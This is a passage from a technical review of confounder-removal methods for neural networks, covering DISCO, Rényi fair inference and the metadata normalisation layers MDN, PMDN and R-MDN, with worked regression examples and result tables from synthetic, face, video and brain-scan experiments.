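| Fishr | – | – | – | 0.727 | 0.814 | 0.645 |
| Trained on unbiased data | 0.757 | 0.889 | 0.976 | 0.904 | 0.908 | – |

The sDISCO row comes from before Kavak and colleagues discovered an error in its code. They report that the corrected version performs better.

DISCOₘ beat all seven baselines on four datasets. It was clearly ahead on dSprites and YaleB, but its lead over CIRCE on Blob was smaller than the variation between runs. CIRCE did better on Waterbirds, and Group DRO did about as well as DISCOₘ on MNLI. DISCOₘ recovered 72–80% of the performance lost to biased training data on dSprites, Blob, FairFace and Waterbirds, but only 53% on YaleB, so a good part of the bias can remain.

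Some of the comparisons favour DISCO. The adversarial network acted on all the training samples without conditioning on the label, so it may have done poorly partly because it enforced the wrong kind of independence. An adversary trained on a restricted group, as in CF-Net, might have done better. The validation sets for the first five datasets were also unbiased, as in Reimers and colleagues' experiment with crosses and squares. In the 2025 version of DISCO, Kavak and colleagues instead chose settings by the loss on biased validation data, and there DISCO, CIRCE and HSCIC did about equally well on faces and dSprites.

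Kavak and colleagues also used dSprites to measure separately how much of the shortcut each method removed and how much useful information it kept. They first changed only a shape's horizontal position and measured how much the predicted vertical position moved. The average change was 0.058 for sDISCO, 0.064 for both CIRCE and HSCIC, and 0.084 for the adversarial network. Vertical position had a standard deviation of 0.2, so even sDISCO's predictions moved by more than a quarter of a standard deviation. They then changed only the vertical position and measured how well the predictions followed it. *R*² was 0.72 for sDISCO, 0.60 for HSCIC, 0.59 for CIRCE and 0.48 for the adversarial network. CIRCE and HSCIC therefore removed almost as much of the shortcut as sDISCO but lost more of the real signal.

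### Continuous confounders

DISCO works with a continuous confounder such as age because it needs only the distance between two people's values. Baharlouei and colleagues' algorithm needs categories, and they leave continuous variables to future work. One could divide age into bins, but the penalty would not depend on differences within each bin, and narrower bins make chance correlations larger. For yes-or-no predictions that are unrelated to age, ρ_R² still averages (*d* − 1)/(*n* − 1), where *d* is the number of bins and *n* is the batch size. In a batch of 128, this is 0.008 with two bins and 0.24 with 32.

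If both the predictions and the confounder are continuous, an unrestricted maximal correlation is useless in a finite sample. When everyone has a different age and a different prediction, for example, some functions of the two will always be perfectly correlated, so the estimate is 1 even if age and prediction are unrelated. Any practical version has to limit the functions it considers.

*Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features* (Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, 2020) uses neural networks to extend the penalty to regression with continuous protected variables. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020) applies an adversarial version to learned representations instead of predictions. Both methods bring back the second network that the exact calculation avoids. In the experiments of *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* (2025),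 a penalty with a neural estimator often gave slightly lower accuracy than the other penalties, probably because it tends to overestimate the correlation. That paper's alternative restricts the functions to polynomials, which makes the estimate deterministic. A faster variant saved considerable training time but left slightly more unfairness.

### Several confounders at once

Rényi fair inference handles several categorical variables by combining them into one. Two yes-or-no variables become one variable with four values, so the penalty also covers differences that appear only in a particular combination, such as older women. But the number of groups multiplies with each added variable, as it does in stratification. Five yes-or-no variables give 32 combinations, or an average of four people per combination in a batch of 128. The chance value is then 0.24, the same as for 32 age bins. According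 to *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025), an earlier maximal-correlation penalty for continuous variables could handle only one protected variable.

DISCO instead treats several confounders as the coordinates of a point and measures the distance between points, so it can handle a mix of continuous and categorical variables without adding a network for each. However, the distance depends on the variables' scales. If age is in years and sex is coded as 0 or 1, the distance between two people 20 years apart is 20 if they have the same sex and 20.02 if they do not, so the penalty would almost ignore sex. Standardising the variables first reduces this problem.

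Kavak and colleagues tested two biases together by training networks to classify shapes as large or small when horizontal and vertical position were misleading. With both positions in the penalty, sDISCO almost eliminated their influence and kept accuracy high. With only horizontal position in the penalty, the influence of both fell substantially, but some remained. The influence of vertical position may have fallen because it was related to horizontal position, but in practice an unrecorded bias will not always be related to a recorded one. In a simulation in the 2025 version, the network had to predict the rotation of a three-dimensional object regardless of its brightness, size and three position coordinates. DISCO did slightly better than HSCIC, while CIRCE did poorly.

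### Batch size and the penalty weight

Rényi fair inference needs each batch to include enough people in every combination of predicted class and protected variable, and its equalised-odds version also divides the batch by true label. DISCO needs each batch to include enough people with similar labels. A batch of 64 may be ample for a yes-or-no diagnosis, but if the label is continuous and the bandwidth covers only a tenth of the batch, each local estimate depends on about six people. Kavak and colleagues used batches as large as each dataset allowed in their 2025 experiments, and sDISCO's lower memory use makes large batches easier to use. CIRCE avoids part of the problem because its regression on the label uses separate data, but it still estimates the dependence on the residuals from each batch.

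Both penalties are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which makes λ easier to set than for an unscaled measure such as CIRCE. Kavak and colleagues searched values from 0.1 to 10 for DISCO and from 0.1 to 1,000 for CIRCE. With kernel settings included, the search took 36 training runs for DISCO, 125 for CIRCE and 108 for HSCIC. Rényi fair inference for categorical variables has no bandwidth, so λ is its only extra setting.

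The right λ depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. Baharlouei and colleagues also applied their penalty to clustering, aiming for the same proportion of the protected group in every cluster. Raising λ to 0.005 removed much of the imbalance with only a small increase in the clustering loss. Removing all of it required a λ of at least 1, which could increase the loss drastically.

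## Metadata normalisation: regressing the confounder out inside the network

In metadata normalisation (MDN), Lu and colleagues' method for residualising features during training, a layer fits a linear regression of each feature on the confounder at every training step and passes on only the residual. The regression has an exact solution, so the layer has no weights to train. MDN also needs no second network or penalty weight. Lu and colleagues report that it uses almost no extra memory and that training takes about as long as without it.

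### The layer as a regression

Take one feature and *N* training samples. Let **f** be the list of the feature's *N* values, and **X** a table with one row per sample and one column per metadata variable. The model is

**f** = **X**β + **r**,

where β contains one coefficient per column and **r** is the residual. Least squares chooses the β that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. At that minimum, **X**ᵀ(**f** − **X**β) = 0, which means that no metadata column has any linear relationship left with the residual. Solving for β gives

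β = (**X**ᵀ**X**)⁻¹**X**ᵀ**f**,

and the layer's output is

**r** = **f** − **X**β = (**I** − **P**)**f**, with **P** = **X**(**X**ᵀ**X**)⁻¹**X**ᵀ.

The matrix **P** projects **f**, a vector with one entry per sample, onto the space spanned by the metadata columns. The layer subtracts this projection, **Pf**, from **f**, so a feature with no linear relationship to the metadata passes through unchanged. Each feature gets its own coefficients, so a layer with 84 features and one confounder has 84 slopes.

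Regressing the confounder out of the raw pixels, a simpler approach, seems not to work. Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, using 10,686 brain scans of children to predict sex, with a pubertal development score as the confounder. The squared distance correlation (dcor²) between the features and the puberty score was 0.017 for boys and 0.024 for girls, slightly higher than the 0.013 and 0.022 for a network with no correction.

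### Why the regression includes the label

A regression on the confounder alone removes too much when the confounder is correlated with the label. Four samples are enough to show this:

| Sample | Confounder *c* | Label *y* | Feature *f* | *f* − 3.5*c* | *f* − 2*c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 (healthy) | −2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 (healthy) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 (ill) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
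| 4 | 1 | 1 (ill) | 5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The feature here equals 2*c* + 3*y*, so the disease raises it by 3. The raw class averages differ by 5 because people with the disease also have higher values of the confounder.

Regressing *f* on *c* alone gives a slope of 3.5 instead of 2, because the slope then includes part of the label's effect. After subtracting 3.5*c*, the class averages are 0.75 and 2.25, a difference of 1.5, which is half the true effect. A healthy person (sample 1) now has the same value as an ill one (sample 4).

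Lu and colleagues therefore add the label to **X** as an extra column. The regression then gives the correct coefficients, 2 for the confounder and 3 for the label. The layer subtracts only the confounder term, 2*c*, which leaves every healthy person at 0 and every ill person at 3.

Chaibub Neto (2020) proves in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* that, in general, regressing on the confounder alone keeps only a fraction 1 − *r*² of the label's effect, where *r* is the correlation between label and confounder. In the four samples, *r*² is 0.5, so half of the effect remains. In the example of 1,000 scans, diagnosis and age group have a correlation of 0.9, so only 19% would remain.

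The label column also changes MDN's target from a linear version of marginal independence to a linear version of conditional independence given the label. Over all four samples, the corrected feature still has a correlation of 0.71 with the confounder, because the ill have higher values of both, but there is no correlation within either class. A feature that encodes only age gets a label coefficient of zero, so the layer removes it completely.

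Like CF-Net's restricted group, this regression requires some overlap in age between the ill and the healthy. If all the ill are old and all the healthy are young, the age and label columns contain the same information, **X**ᵀ**X** has no inverse, and no regression can divide the effect between them. A strong but imperfect correlation makes the coefficients noisy. In ordinary regression, it multiplies the variance of the age coefficient by 1/(1 − *r*²), about 5 for the 1,000 scans.

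### Estimating the regression from a batch

The exact solution uses all *N* samples, but a training step computes features for only a batch of *M*. Lu and colleagues split the formula into two parts. The matrix **X**ᵀ**X** depends only on the metadata, which do not change during training, so they compute its inverse once from the whole training set. The other part, **X**ᵀ**f**, changes whenever the features do, and they estimate it from the batch:

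β̂ = (*N*/*M*)(**X**ᵀ**X**)⁻¹ Σ **x**ᵢ*f*ᵢ,

where the sum runs over the batch and **x**ᵢ is the metadata of sample *i*, including its label.

The estimate is right on average but can be far off in a small batch. In the four-sample example, a batch containing only samples 1 and 4 gives a confounder coefficient of 6 instead of 2. Subtracting 6*c* turns the features −2 and 5 into 4 and −1, so the healthy person now scores higher than the ill one. A batch of samples 2 and 3 gives a coefficient of −2, and the two estimates average to the correct value of 2.

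The errors occur because the formula combines feature values from the batch with metadata statistics from the whole training set. A regression fitted only to samples 1 and 4 would have found the exact coefficients, but one fitted only to samples 2 and 3 could not have determined the confounder's coefficient, because the confounder is 0 in both. The precomputed inverse avoids that failure, which matters for metadata with many categories because a batch will often contain none of the rare ones. Lu and colleagues also wanted to avoid inverting a matrix at every step, though that matrix is small when there are only a few metadata columns.

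### Correcting new samples requires their metadata

At test time there may be only one patient, which is too few for a regression. The layer therefore keeps a running average of its coefficients during training,

βₖ = ηβ̂ₖ + (1 − η)βₖ₋₁,

where *k* counts the batches and η sets how much weight the newest estimate gets. For a new sample, the layer subtracts the confounder's part using the last βₖ. It does not need the new patient's label. Vento, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models*, describe how the implementation drops the label column and its coefficient at this stage. They also list the switch from batch estimates to a running average as a weakness, because it can make the layer behave differently in use than in training.

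The MDN layer needs a new patient's confounder value to apply its correction. CF-Net, by contrast, uses age only to train the adversary, so it can diagnose a patient of unknown age from the scan alone. In the four-sample example, a new healthy person with *c* = 1 has a feature value of 2, which the correction reduces to 0, the healthy value. Without the correction, the person would be wrongly diagnosed as ill, because 2 is closer to the ill value of 3 than to 0. The requirement may also be awkward when the confounder is a protected variable, because a system corrected for skin shade has to record or estimate each person's skin shade before it can make a prediction.

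Using the confounder at test time can also help. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) applies the same correction to a network after training. It regresses each of the 16 features in the last hidden layer on the label and the confounder, then subtracts the confounder's contribution from both training and test features. The task was to distinguish digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agreed with the label in 98% of the training images, while agreement in the test images ranged from 98% down to 10%.

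The uncorrected network got steadily worse as the agreement fell. Rebalancing the training images helped, but accuracy still dropped considerably on the most altered test sets. With the corrected features, accuracy remained high throughout. Chaibub Neto explains that a classifier trained on balanced data has not learned to rely on colour, but colour still affects the features it receives. When the test images had the same 98% agreement as the training images, the correction lowered accuracy, as expected, because it removed a shortcut that still worked.

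### A synthetic test with a known ceiling

On real data, nobody knows how accurate a network can be without using the confounder. Lu and colleagues therefore generated 2,000 small images in two groups. In each image, the intensity of two bright blobs on one diagonal is the real signal, and the intensity of a third blob elsewhere is the confounder. Both intensities are random numbers, between 1 and 4 in group 1 and between 3 and 6 in group 2. Within a group, the two are unrelated.

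A classifier that uses only the real signal is certain of the group when the intensity is below 3 or above 4. Between 3 and 4, both groups are equally likely, so it can only guess. One third of the images fall in this range, and half of the guesses are wrong, which gives a maximum accuracy of

1 − ½ × ⅓ = 83.3%.

A classifier that also uses the confounder has to guess only when both intensities are between 3 and 4, which happens in one ninth of the images. Its maximum is

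1 − ½ × 1/9 = 94.4%.

An accuracy well above 83.3% therefore shows that a network uses the confounder. But a network that used only the confounder would reach exactly 83.3%, so that accuracy does not show that a network ignores it. The dcor² between features and confounder helps distinguish the two cases. Lu and colleagues calculated it separately within each group and averaged the results, so zero is the right target.

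They trained each network 100 times at each of three batch sizes. "MDN, one layer" has MDN only after the first fully connected layer, near the end of the network, while "MDN, several layers" also has it after the convolutional layers.

| | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 | Batch of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | | | |
| No normalisation | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Batch normalisation | 93.2% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
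| MDN, one layer | 90.7% | 86.7% | 82.4% |
| MDN, several layers | 89.5% | 82.8% | 83.4% |
| **dcor² with the confounder** | | | |
| No normalisation | 0.399 | 0.464 | 0.479 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.331 | 0.289 | 0.273 |
| MDN, one layer | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.028 |
| MDN, several layers | 0.181 | 0.017 | 0.003 |

The network without normalisation came within 0.3 points of the 94.4% maximum achievable with the confounder, so it used the confounder almost perfectly. With a batch of 2,000, the whole dataset, MDN in several layers removed nearly all of the dependence, and accuracy matched the maximum achievable without the confounder. With a batch of 200, almost half of the original dependence remained, and accuracy was still 6 points above that second maximum.

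Batches of 200 are larger than many medical networks can use, because three-dimensional scans take up a lot of memory. Shah and colleagues repeated the test with smaller batches and a slightly different set-up. With batches of 2, MDN was much worse than no correction. The dcor² was 0.98 in one group and almost exactly 1 in the other, compared with about 0.4 without MDN, so the features were almost a copy of the confounder. One would expect this from coefficients as wrong as the 6 in the four-sample example, because subtracting too much of the confounder puts it back into the feature with the opposite sign.

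Their results improved as batches grew, with dcor² in the two groups falling from 0.14 and 0.05 with batches of 16 to 0.01 and 0.00 with batches of 256. These values are lower than Lu and colleagues' at similar batch sizes, so the batch size MDN needs seems to depend on the network and its training.

The same problem occurred on the children's brain scans, where Shah and colleagues could fit at most 128 scans in a batch. With MDN, the dcor² between features and puberty was 0.033 for boys and 0.062 for girls, more than twice as high as without any correction. MDN would have appeared to help if judged by accuracy alone, because it predicted sex with 87.6% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for the uncorrected network. Two later versions of the layer, one with trainable coefficients (PMDN) and one that updates them recursively (R-MDN), are meant to remove the dependence on large batches.

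### Skin shade in face images

In their first test on real data, Lu and colleagues classified gender in 1,253 photographs of members of parliament, 561 women and 692 men, with skin shade rated from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). They started from a network trained on everyday photographs, which was less accurate on darker faces, and trained it further with MDN to remove the effect of shade, using a batch size of 250.

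| | No normalisation | Batch normalisation | MDN, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, lightest shade | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy, darkest shade | 87.6% | 88.5% | 91.0% |
| Accuracy, average over shades | 93.4% | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| dcor² with shade, women | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| dcor² with shade, men | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

MDN raised accuracy for every shade, but it helped the darkest faces most, which narrowed the gap between the lightest and darkest faces from 7.6 points to 5.2. Normalisation in general is unlikely to explain the improvement for dark faces, because batch normalisation raised accuracy on the darkest faces by only 0.9 points.

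The effect on the features was less uniform, as their dependence on shade fell by more than half for women but rose slightly for men. MDN did make the dependence similar for women and men, whereas in the uncorrected network it was much stronger for women. In the conference version of the paper, Lu and colleagues describe MDN's value as the lowest for both sexes, but their table gives the uncorrected network a lower value for men.

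Accuracy could rise here because shade was probably not much of a shortcut. A confounder that varies without predicting the label adds noise to the features, and removing that noise makes the classes easier to separate.

### Scenes in video

A network can recognise many actions in video from the background, without learning anything about movement. Someone in a swimming pool, for example, is probably swimming. Lu and colleagues tested whether MDN could remove this reliance on the background in a collection of 572,000 clips. They represented the 50 most common scenes by 50 yes-or-no columns and added one MDN layer near the end of the network, with a batch size of 256.

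They measured performance by mean average precision. For each action, the network ranks all clips by how strongly it predicts that action, and the score is higher when the correct clips are nearer the top.

| | dcor² with scene | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 0.307 | 42.4% |
| Batch normalisation | 0.335 | 39.7% |
| MDN, one layer | 0.182 | 40.3% |

MDN scored slightly higher than batch normalisation, which the standard version of this network uses, but 2.1 points lower than the same network without normalisation. Lu and colleagues suggest that the correction may have prevented a shortcut or removed useful information, but their test cannot distinguish between these explanations. The validation clips came from the same collection as the training clips, so the usual scenes still helped to predict the action. A fairer test would use clips of actions in unusual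 places.

The remaining dcor² of 0.182 is also hard to interpret. Swimming happens mostly in pools, so even features that encoded only the action would be statistically related to the scene. But a batch of 256 clips averages only about five for each of 50 scenes, so the regression was probably noisy and some direct dependence likely remained.

### HIV and cognitive impairment in scans from three sources

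The last experiment had the most serious confounding. The network had to make two yes-or-no predictions from a brain scan: whether the person had HIV, and whether they had cognitive impairment. This divides people into four groups: healthy controls, people with HIV only, people with mild cognitive impairment only, and people with both (HIV-associated neurocognitive disorder). The researchers wanted good results on scans from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), but these included only 37 people with HIV alone. They therefore added training scans from two other sources:

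| Source | Controls | HIV only | Impairment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF | 156 | 37 | 335 | 145 |
| SRI International | 75 | 75 | – | – |
| Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) | 229 | – | 397 | – |

Nobody in the ADNI data had HIV, so a network that recognised a scan as coming from ADNI could rule out HIV. Lu and colleagues used the scan's source as the metadata. They measured recall, the share of each group that the network classified correctly, on only the UCSF scans.

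| | No normalisation | Batch normalisation | MDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, controls | 8.3% | 9.6% | 41.7% |
| Recall, HIV only | 63.0% | 62.2% | 32.4% |
| Recall, impairment only | 37.8% | 54.6% | 73.7% |
| Recall, both | 42.1% | 55.9% | 42.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 37.8% | 45.6% | 47.5% |
| dcor² with source | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

MDN removed most of the information about the source but raised balanced accuracy by only 1.9 points over batch normalisation, because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The number of controls classified correctly rose from about 15 of 156 to 65, while the number of people with HIV alone who were classified correctly fell from about 23 of 37 to 12.

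Recall rose in both groups without HIV and fell in both groups with it, which suggests that the corrected network predicted HIV less often. The make-up of the batches may explain this. Each batch of 80 people contained 10 from every available combination of source and group. Half of those from UCSF and SRI had HIV, compared with none of those from ADNI. The baseline probability of HIV would therefore be 50% for a network that recognised a UCSF scan, but 30 in 80, or 37.5%, for one that could not identify the source. If so, the uncorrected networks had misclassified healthy UCSF patients as having HIV partly because their scans came from UCSF.

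The correction made recall more even across the groups, reducing its standard deviation from 25.2 to 18.1 points, but the corrected network is not clearly better. That depends on whether a missed infection is worse than a false alarm, which balanced accuracy does not take into account. Training also continued until accuracy on the test folds levelled off, so the test data influenced when it stopped. A difference of 1.9 points could easily be due to chance.

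### Several confounders at once

MDN handles an additional confounder by adding a column to **X**, or several columns if the confounder has many categories. **X** can combine continuous and categorical variables. The rest of the network stays the same, whereas adversarial training generally needs another adversary or output for each confounder. The regression also divides the effect between correlated confounders, such as age and scanner, as it does between a confounder and the label.

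To model an interaction, such as the earlier example of a scanner that affects only the images of older brains, the researcher has to add a column for the product of age and scanner. Each added column means another coefficient to estimate from the batch. Lu and colleagues' four experiments each removed only one variable, although one of those variables, the scene, took up 50 columns.

### How far stacked linear corrections can remove nonlinear effects

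A single MDN layer removes only the linear part of the relationship between a feature and the confounder. Lu and colleagues suggest that applying MDN to successive layers may gradually remove nonlinear effects too, since the network transforms the features nonlinearly between corrections. Their synthetic test gives this some support. At the largest batch size, MDN in several layers left a dcor² of 0.003, compared with 0.028 for MDN in one layer. At a batch size of 200, where noisy coefficients were the main problem, the difference almost disappeared.

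Stacking MDN layers does not remove every nonlinear effect. In the earlier example of three equal age groups, the feature *c*² is the same for the youngest and oldest, so its regression slope on age is zero and MDN can remove only its average. Anything a later layer computes from this feature will also be the same for both groups, so its slope will be zero too. The middle group will therefore remain identifiable however many MDN layers the network has.

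In other cases, a correction can make the confounder easier to identify from the features. Suppose a feature is −1 or 1 for people scanned on machine A, and −3 or 3 for people scanned on machine B. The averages are equal, so the first MDN layer changes nothing. Most networks then replace negative numbers with zero, which leaves 0 or 1 for machine A and 0 or 3 for machine B. The averages are now 0.5 and 1.5, and a second MDN layer makes them equal by subtracting 1 from everyone scanned on machine B. Their values become −1 or 2, so the two machines no longer share the value 0, and anyone's machine can be identified from this feature alone.

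Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, found this effect in ordinary data tables. In an extreme test, they used the label itself as the "confounder", so regressing it out should have made prediction harder. Logistic regression, a linear method, did get worse, but small neural networks improved on 7 of 10 datasets and decision trees on 8. In one example, a decision tree's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98. It reached 0.99 even after the researchers had shuffled the features to remove any information about the label, so the regression itself had introduced that information. With simulated confounders less strongly related to the label, performance still rose after the correction on 5 of the 10 datasets.

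Hamdan and colleagues regressed fixed measurements on the confounder alone, whereas MDN includes a label column and uses features that adapt during training, so the effect may be weaker in MDN. But the layers after an MDN layer form a nonlinear predictor that can exploit such traces.

This is a reason to put the correction immediately before the output layer, which is linear and can use only linear traces of the confounder. Chaibub Neto gives another reason. Because the output layer classifies by a linear rule, training gives the last hidden features a roughly linear relationship with the label, so a linear regression should fit them well. The argument is weaker for the confounder, because training does not force those features to have a linear relationship with a continuous variable such as age. In Chaibub Neto's simulations with misspecified linear models, the predictions often remained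 correlated with the confounder even among samples with the same label.

Experiments on real images give conflicting results on where to place MDN layers. On the face photographs, Lu and colleagues got slightly better results with MDN in several layers than in one, with average accuracy of 95.1% against 94.2% and average dcor² of 0.07 against 0.08. Shah and colleagues found the opposite on photographs of skin lesions, with age as the confounder and their recursive version of MDN. Without correction, dcor² was 0.086 and accuracy was 71.0%. With one MDN layer just before the output, they were 0.048 and 69.2%. Adding a layer to every block of the network gave a dcor² of 0.074 or 0.093, depending on the position, and reduced accuracy to 53–55%. The differences in dcor² are no larger than the variation between test sets, but the loss of accuracy is clear.

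A researcher who suspects a curved relationship can model it more directly by adding columns for age squared or higher powers. In the example of three age groups, a column for *c*² would remove the remaining effect. However, *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* points out that a very flexible regression also explains some of the feature's variation by chance, and subtracting that part can remove signal unrelated to the confounder. In MDN, the extra columns also make large batches more important, because each batch has to provide an estimate for every column.

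## Metadata normalisation for small batches and changing data: PMDN and R-MDN

MDN estimates its regression coefficients from each batch, which makes them unstable when batches are small and makes the layer behave differently in use than in training. Vento and colleagues add that MDN does not suit online training, in which samples arrive one at a time, and does not work in recurrent networks or some transformers. They also point out that solving a regression for every feature at every step adds training time, although Lu and colleagues found the difference negligible.

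MDN also needs the metadata of the whole training set before training starts, but this is not available in a study that will scan patients for another ten years.

Two later versions of the metadata normalisation layer keep the linear regression but estimate its coefficients differently. PMDN, by Vento and colleagues, trains them by gradient descent, while R-MDN, by Shah and colleagues, updates them with a recursive formula. Both still need a new patient's confounder value to make a diagnosis.

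### PMDN: training the coefficients

Vento and colleagues start from the observation that an MDN layer turns training into two nested problems. Let **f** be the features entering the layer, **X** the metadata, ψ the part of the network after the layer and *W* all the network's weights. The outer problem is the main task,

min over *W* of *L*(ψ(**f** − **X**β), *y*),

and the inner problem is the regression that determines β,

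min over β of ‖**f** − **X**β‖².

The features depend on *W*, so the inner problem has a new solution after every training step. A penalty method avoids solving it exactly each time by adding the inner objective to the outer one:

min over *W* and β of *L*(ψ(**f** − **X**β), *y*) + λ‖**f** − **X**β‖².

The algorithm that Vento and colleagues give does not minimise this sum. It alternates between two updates:

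1. Keep the network fixed and take a gradient step on β to lower the regression error ‖**f** − **X**β‖².
2. Keep β fixed and take a gradient step on *W* to lower the task loss *L*.

Each update uses only one of the two losses, so λ drops out and nothing penalises the network for encoding the confounder. As in MDN, only the subtraction removes the confounder's effect.

This separation is probably an advantage, because minimising the full sum would have two unwanted effects. The task loss would also train β, which multiplies the confounder, so the layer could add age to the features instead of subtracting it. The regression error would also train the network, and would reward features that contain only age, because the error is zero when the features are an exact linear function of the confounder.

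The algorithm still needs tuning, because the two updates have separate learning rates. If the rate for β is too low, β lags behind the changing features and part of the confounder's effect remains. A rate that is too high makes β follow the noise in each batch, as it does in MDN. Vento and colleagues place layer normalisation, which rescales each sample's features to a common mean and spread, before PMDN layers to make the features steadier.

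They first repeated the synthetic test in which a network that ignores the confounder can reach at most 83.3% accuracy. PMDN, unlike MDN, gave consistent results at every batch size they tried.

### Site, age and sex in 1,262 brain scans

PMDN's main test used largely the same scans as MDN's test and the same two diagnoses, HIV and cognitive impairment, but with three confounders instead of one. Chance accuracy over the four groups of people is 25%.

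| Source | People | Mean age | Women | People with HIV | People with impairment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF | 486 | 67.0 | 20% | 182 | 293 |
| ADNI | 626 | 75.2 | 40% | 0 | 397 |
| SRI International | 150 | 50.7 | 29% | 75 | 0 |

The confounders are correlated with one another and with both labels. Everyone with HIV, for example, came from the two sources with younger participants.

Vento and colleagues compared five networks at batch sizes from 20 to 240, the largest that their hardware allowed. Accuracy is the average over the four groups. The figures for age and sex are correlations with the network's two outputs, ignoring the sign, and the figure for site is a squared distance correlation (dcor²). These are the results for batches of 240:

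| | No correction | Batch normalisation | Adversarial | MDN | PMDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 43.5% | 42.2% | 27.8% | 46.2% | 51.9% |
| Age | 0.488 | 0.369 | 0.382 | 0.185 | 0.180 |
| Sex | 0.226 | 0.225 | 0.172 | 0.173 | 0.166 |
| Site | 0.456 | 0.275 | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.158 |

PMDN was the most accurate at every batch size, and its accuracy hardly depended on batch size. With batches of 20, it reached 51.3%, while MDN fell to 41.2%. But PMDN removed only about as much of the confounders as MDN did. With batches of 240, it left slightly less of age and sex and slightly more of site. Even with batches of 20, the figures for age, sex and site were 0.213, 0.141 and 0.155 for PMDN and 0.235, 0.172 and 0.132 for MDN.

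PMDN's advantage in this test was therefore accuracy, but the trainable coefficients may not be the reason for it. The PMDN network also had layer normalisation, which the MDN network lacked, and Vento and colleagues did not test the two changes separately. The size of the lead is also uncertain, because the published table gives no standard deviations and the uncorrected network's accuracy varied with batch size, from 43.5% to 49.7%. PMDN led the uncorrected network by 8.4 points with batches of 240 but by only 1.0 with batches of 80.

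The remaining correlations overstate the confounding that is left, because they are not conditional on the diagnosis. The group sizes imply that a perfect prediction of HIV would have a dcor² of 0.21 with site, and a perfect prediction of impairment would have 0.06. The average, about 0.13, is close to the values for MDN and PMDN. For the same reason, a perfect diagnosis would also correlate somewhat with age.

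The adversarial network had the lowest dependence on site, but its accuracy of 27.8% was barely above chance, and its outputs still correlated with age at 0.382. With batches of 160, that correlation was 0.543, higher than the uncorrected network's 0.488. Vento and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial training works poorly with several confounders, because each one needs its own adversarial component.

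That conclusion may be too broad. CF-Net restricts its adversary to people with the same diagnosis, but they do not mention doing this with theirs. Without that restriction, the adversary penalises a correct diagnosis, because diagnosis here is related to all three confounders. Dinsdale and colleagues had a similar failure when they trained a sex adversary on everyone, and fixed it by choosing a balanced subset.

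### R-MDN: updating the regression sample by sample

R-MDN uses recursive least squares, a method that adds one sample at a time to a regression without revisiting the earlier ones. It stores two things: the coefficients β, and the matrix **P** = (**X**ᵀ**X**)⁻¹, which shows how well the data so far determine each coefficient. For a new sample with metadata **x** (including the label) and feature value *f*, the update has four steps:

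1. Compute the error of the current prediction, *e* = *f* − **x**ᵀβ.
2. Compute the gain, **K** = **Px** / (1 + **x**ᵀ**Px**), which sets how far each coefficient should move.
3. Update the coefficients, β ← β + **K***e*.
4. Update the matrix, **P** ← **P** − **Kx**ᵀ**P**.

The last step is the Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of one sample,

(**X**ᵀ**X** + **xx**ᵀ)⁻¹ = **P** − **Pxx**ᵀ**P** / (1 + **x**ᵀ**Px**),

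so the layer never has to invert the whole matrix again.

In the earlier four-sample example, the first three samples have confounder values of −1, 0 and 0, labels of 0, 0 and 1, and features of −2, 0 and 3. A regression on these three gives coefficients of 2 for the confounder and 3 for the label, and **P** is the identity matrix. Suppose the next sample has a confounder value of 1, a label of 1 and a feature of 8. The coefficients predict 2 + 3 = 5, so the error is 3. The gain is (1, 1)/(1 + 2) = (⅓, ⅓), and the new coefficients are (2, 3) + 3 × (⅓, ⅓) = (3, 4). An ordinary regression on all four samples gives the same coefficients.

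If the new feature had been 5, the error would have been zero and R-MDN's coefficients would not have changed. In the same example, MDN estimated a confounder coefficient of 6 instead of 2, even though the two samples in its batch fitted the true coefficients perfectly. PMDN's gradient is also proportional to the prediction errors, so both PMDN and R-MDN should work better than MDN with small batches.

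Recursive least squares is exact for fixed data, but a network's features change as it trains, so the stored coefficients partly reflect features the network no longer computes. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the estimates are reliable in practice. However, the published update weights old and new samples equally, so the estimates should lag somewhat. If a feature's slope on age is 2 for the first 1,000 samples and training then changes it to 4, the estimate after another 1,000 similar samples will be about 3. Many versions of recursive least squares use a forgetting factor to reduce the weight of old samples. In PMDN, gradient descent does this automatically.

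Shah and colleagues also add a small number λ to the diagonal of the stored matrix, to smooth the updates and prevent numerical problems. The paper uses the same symbol for **X**ᵀ**X** in one place and for its inverse in another. λ makes the updates smaller, as intended, if it is added to **X**ᵀ**X**, but would make them larger if added to the inverse. In the synthetic test, higher values of λ removed more of the confounder and hardly affected accuracy. λ was zero in both brain-scan experiments.

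For a batch of *B* samples, a related formula updates everything at once but requires inverting a *B* × *B* matrix, so computation grows with *B*³. R-MDN therefore needs the least computation with small batches, where MDN is least accurate. The computation per update does not depend on the size of the training set.

R-MDN also works in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use self-attention to relate the patches to one another. Transformers usually process each image in a batch independently, so a layer that pools statistics over the batch fits poorly. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by updating R-MDN from individual samples.

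### How much the batch size matters

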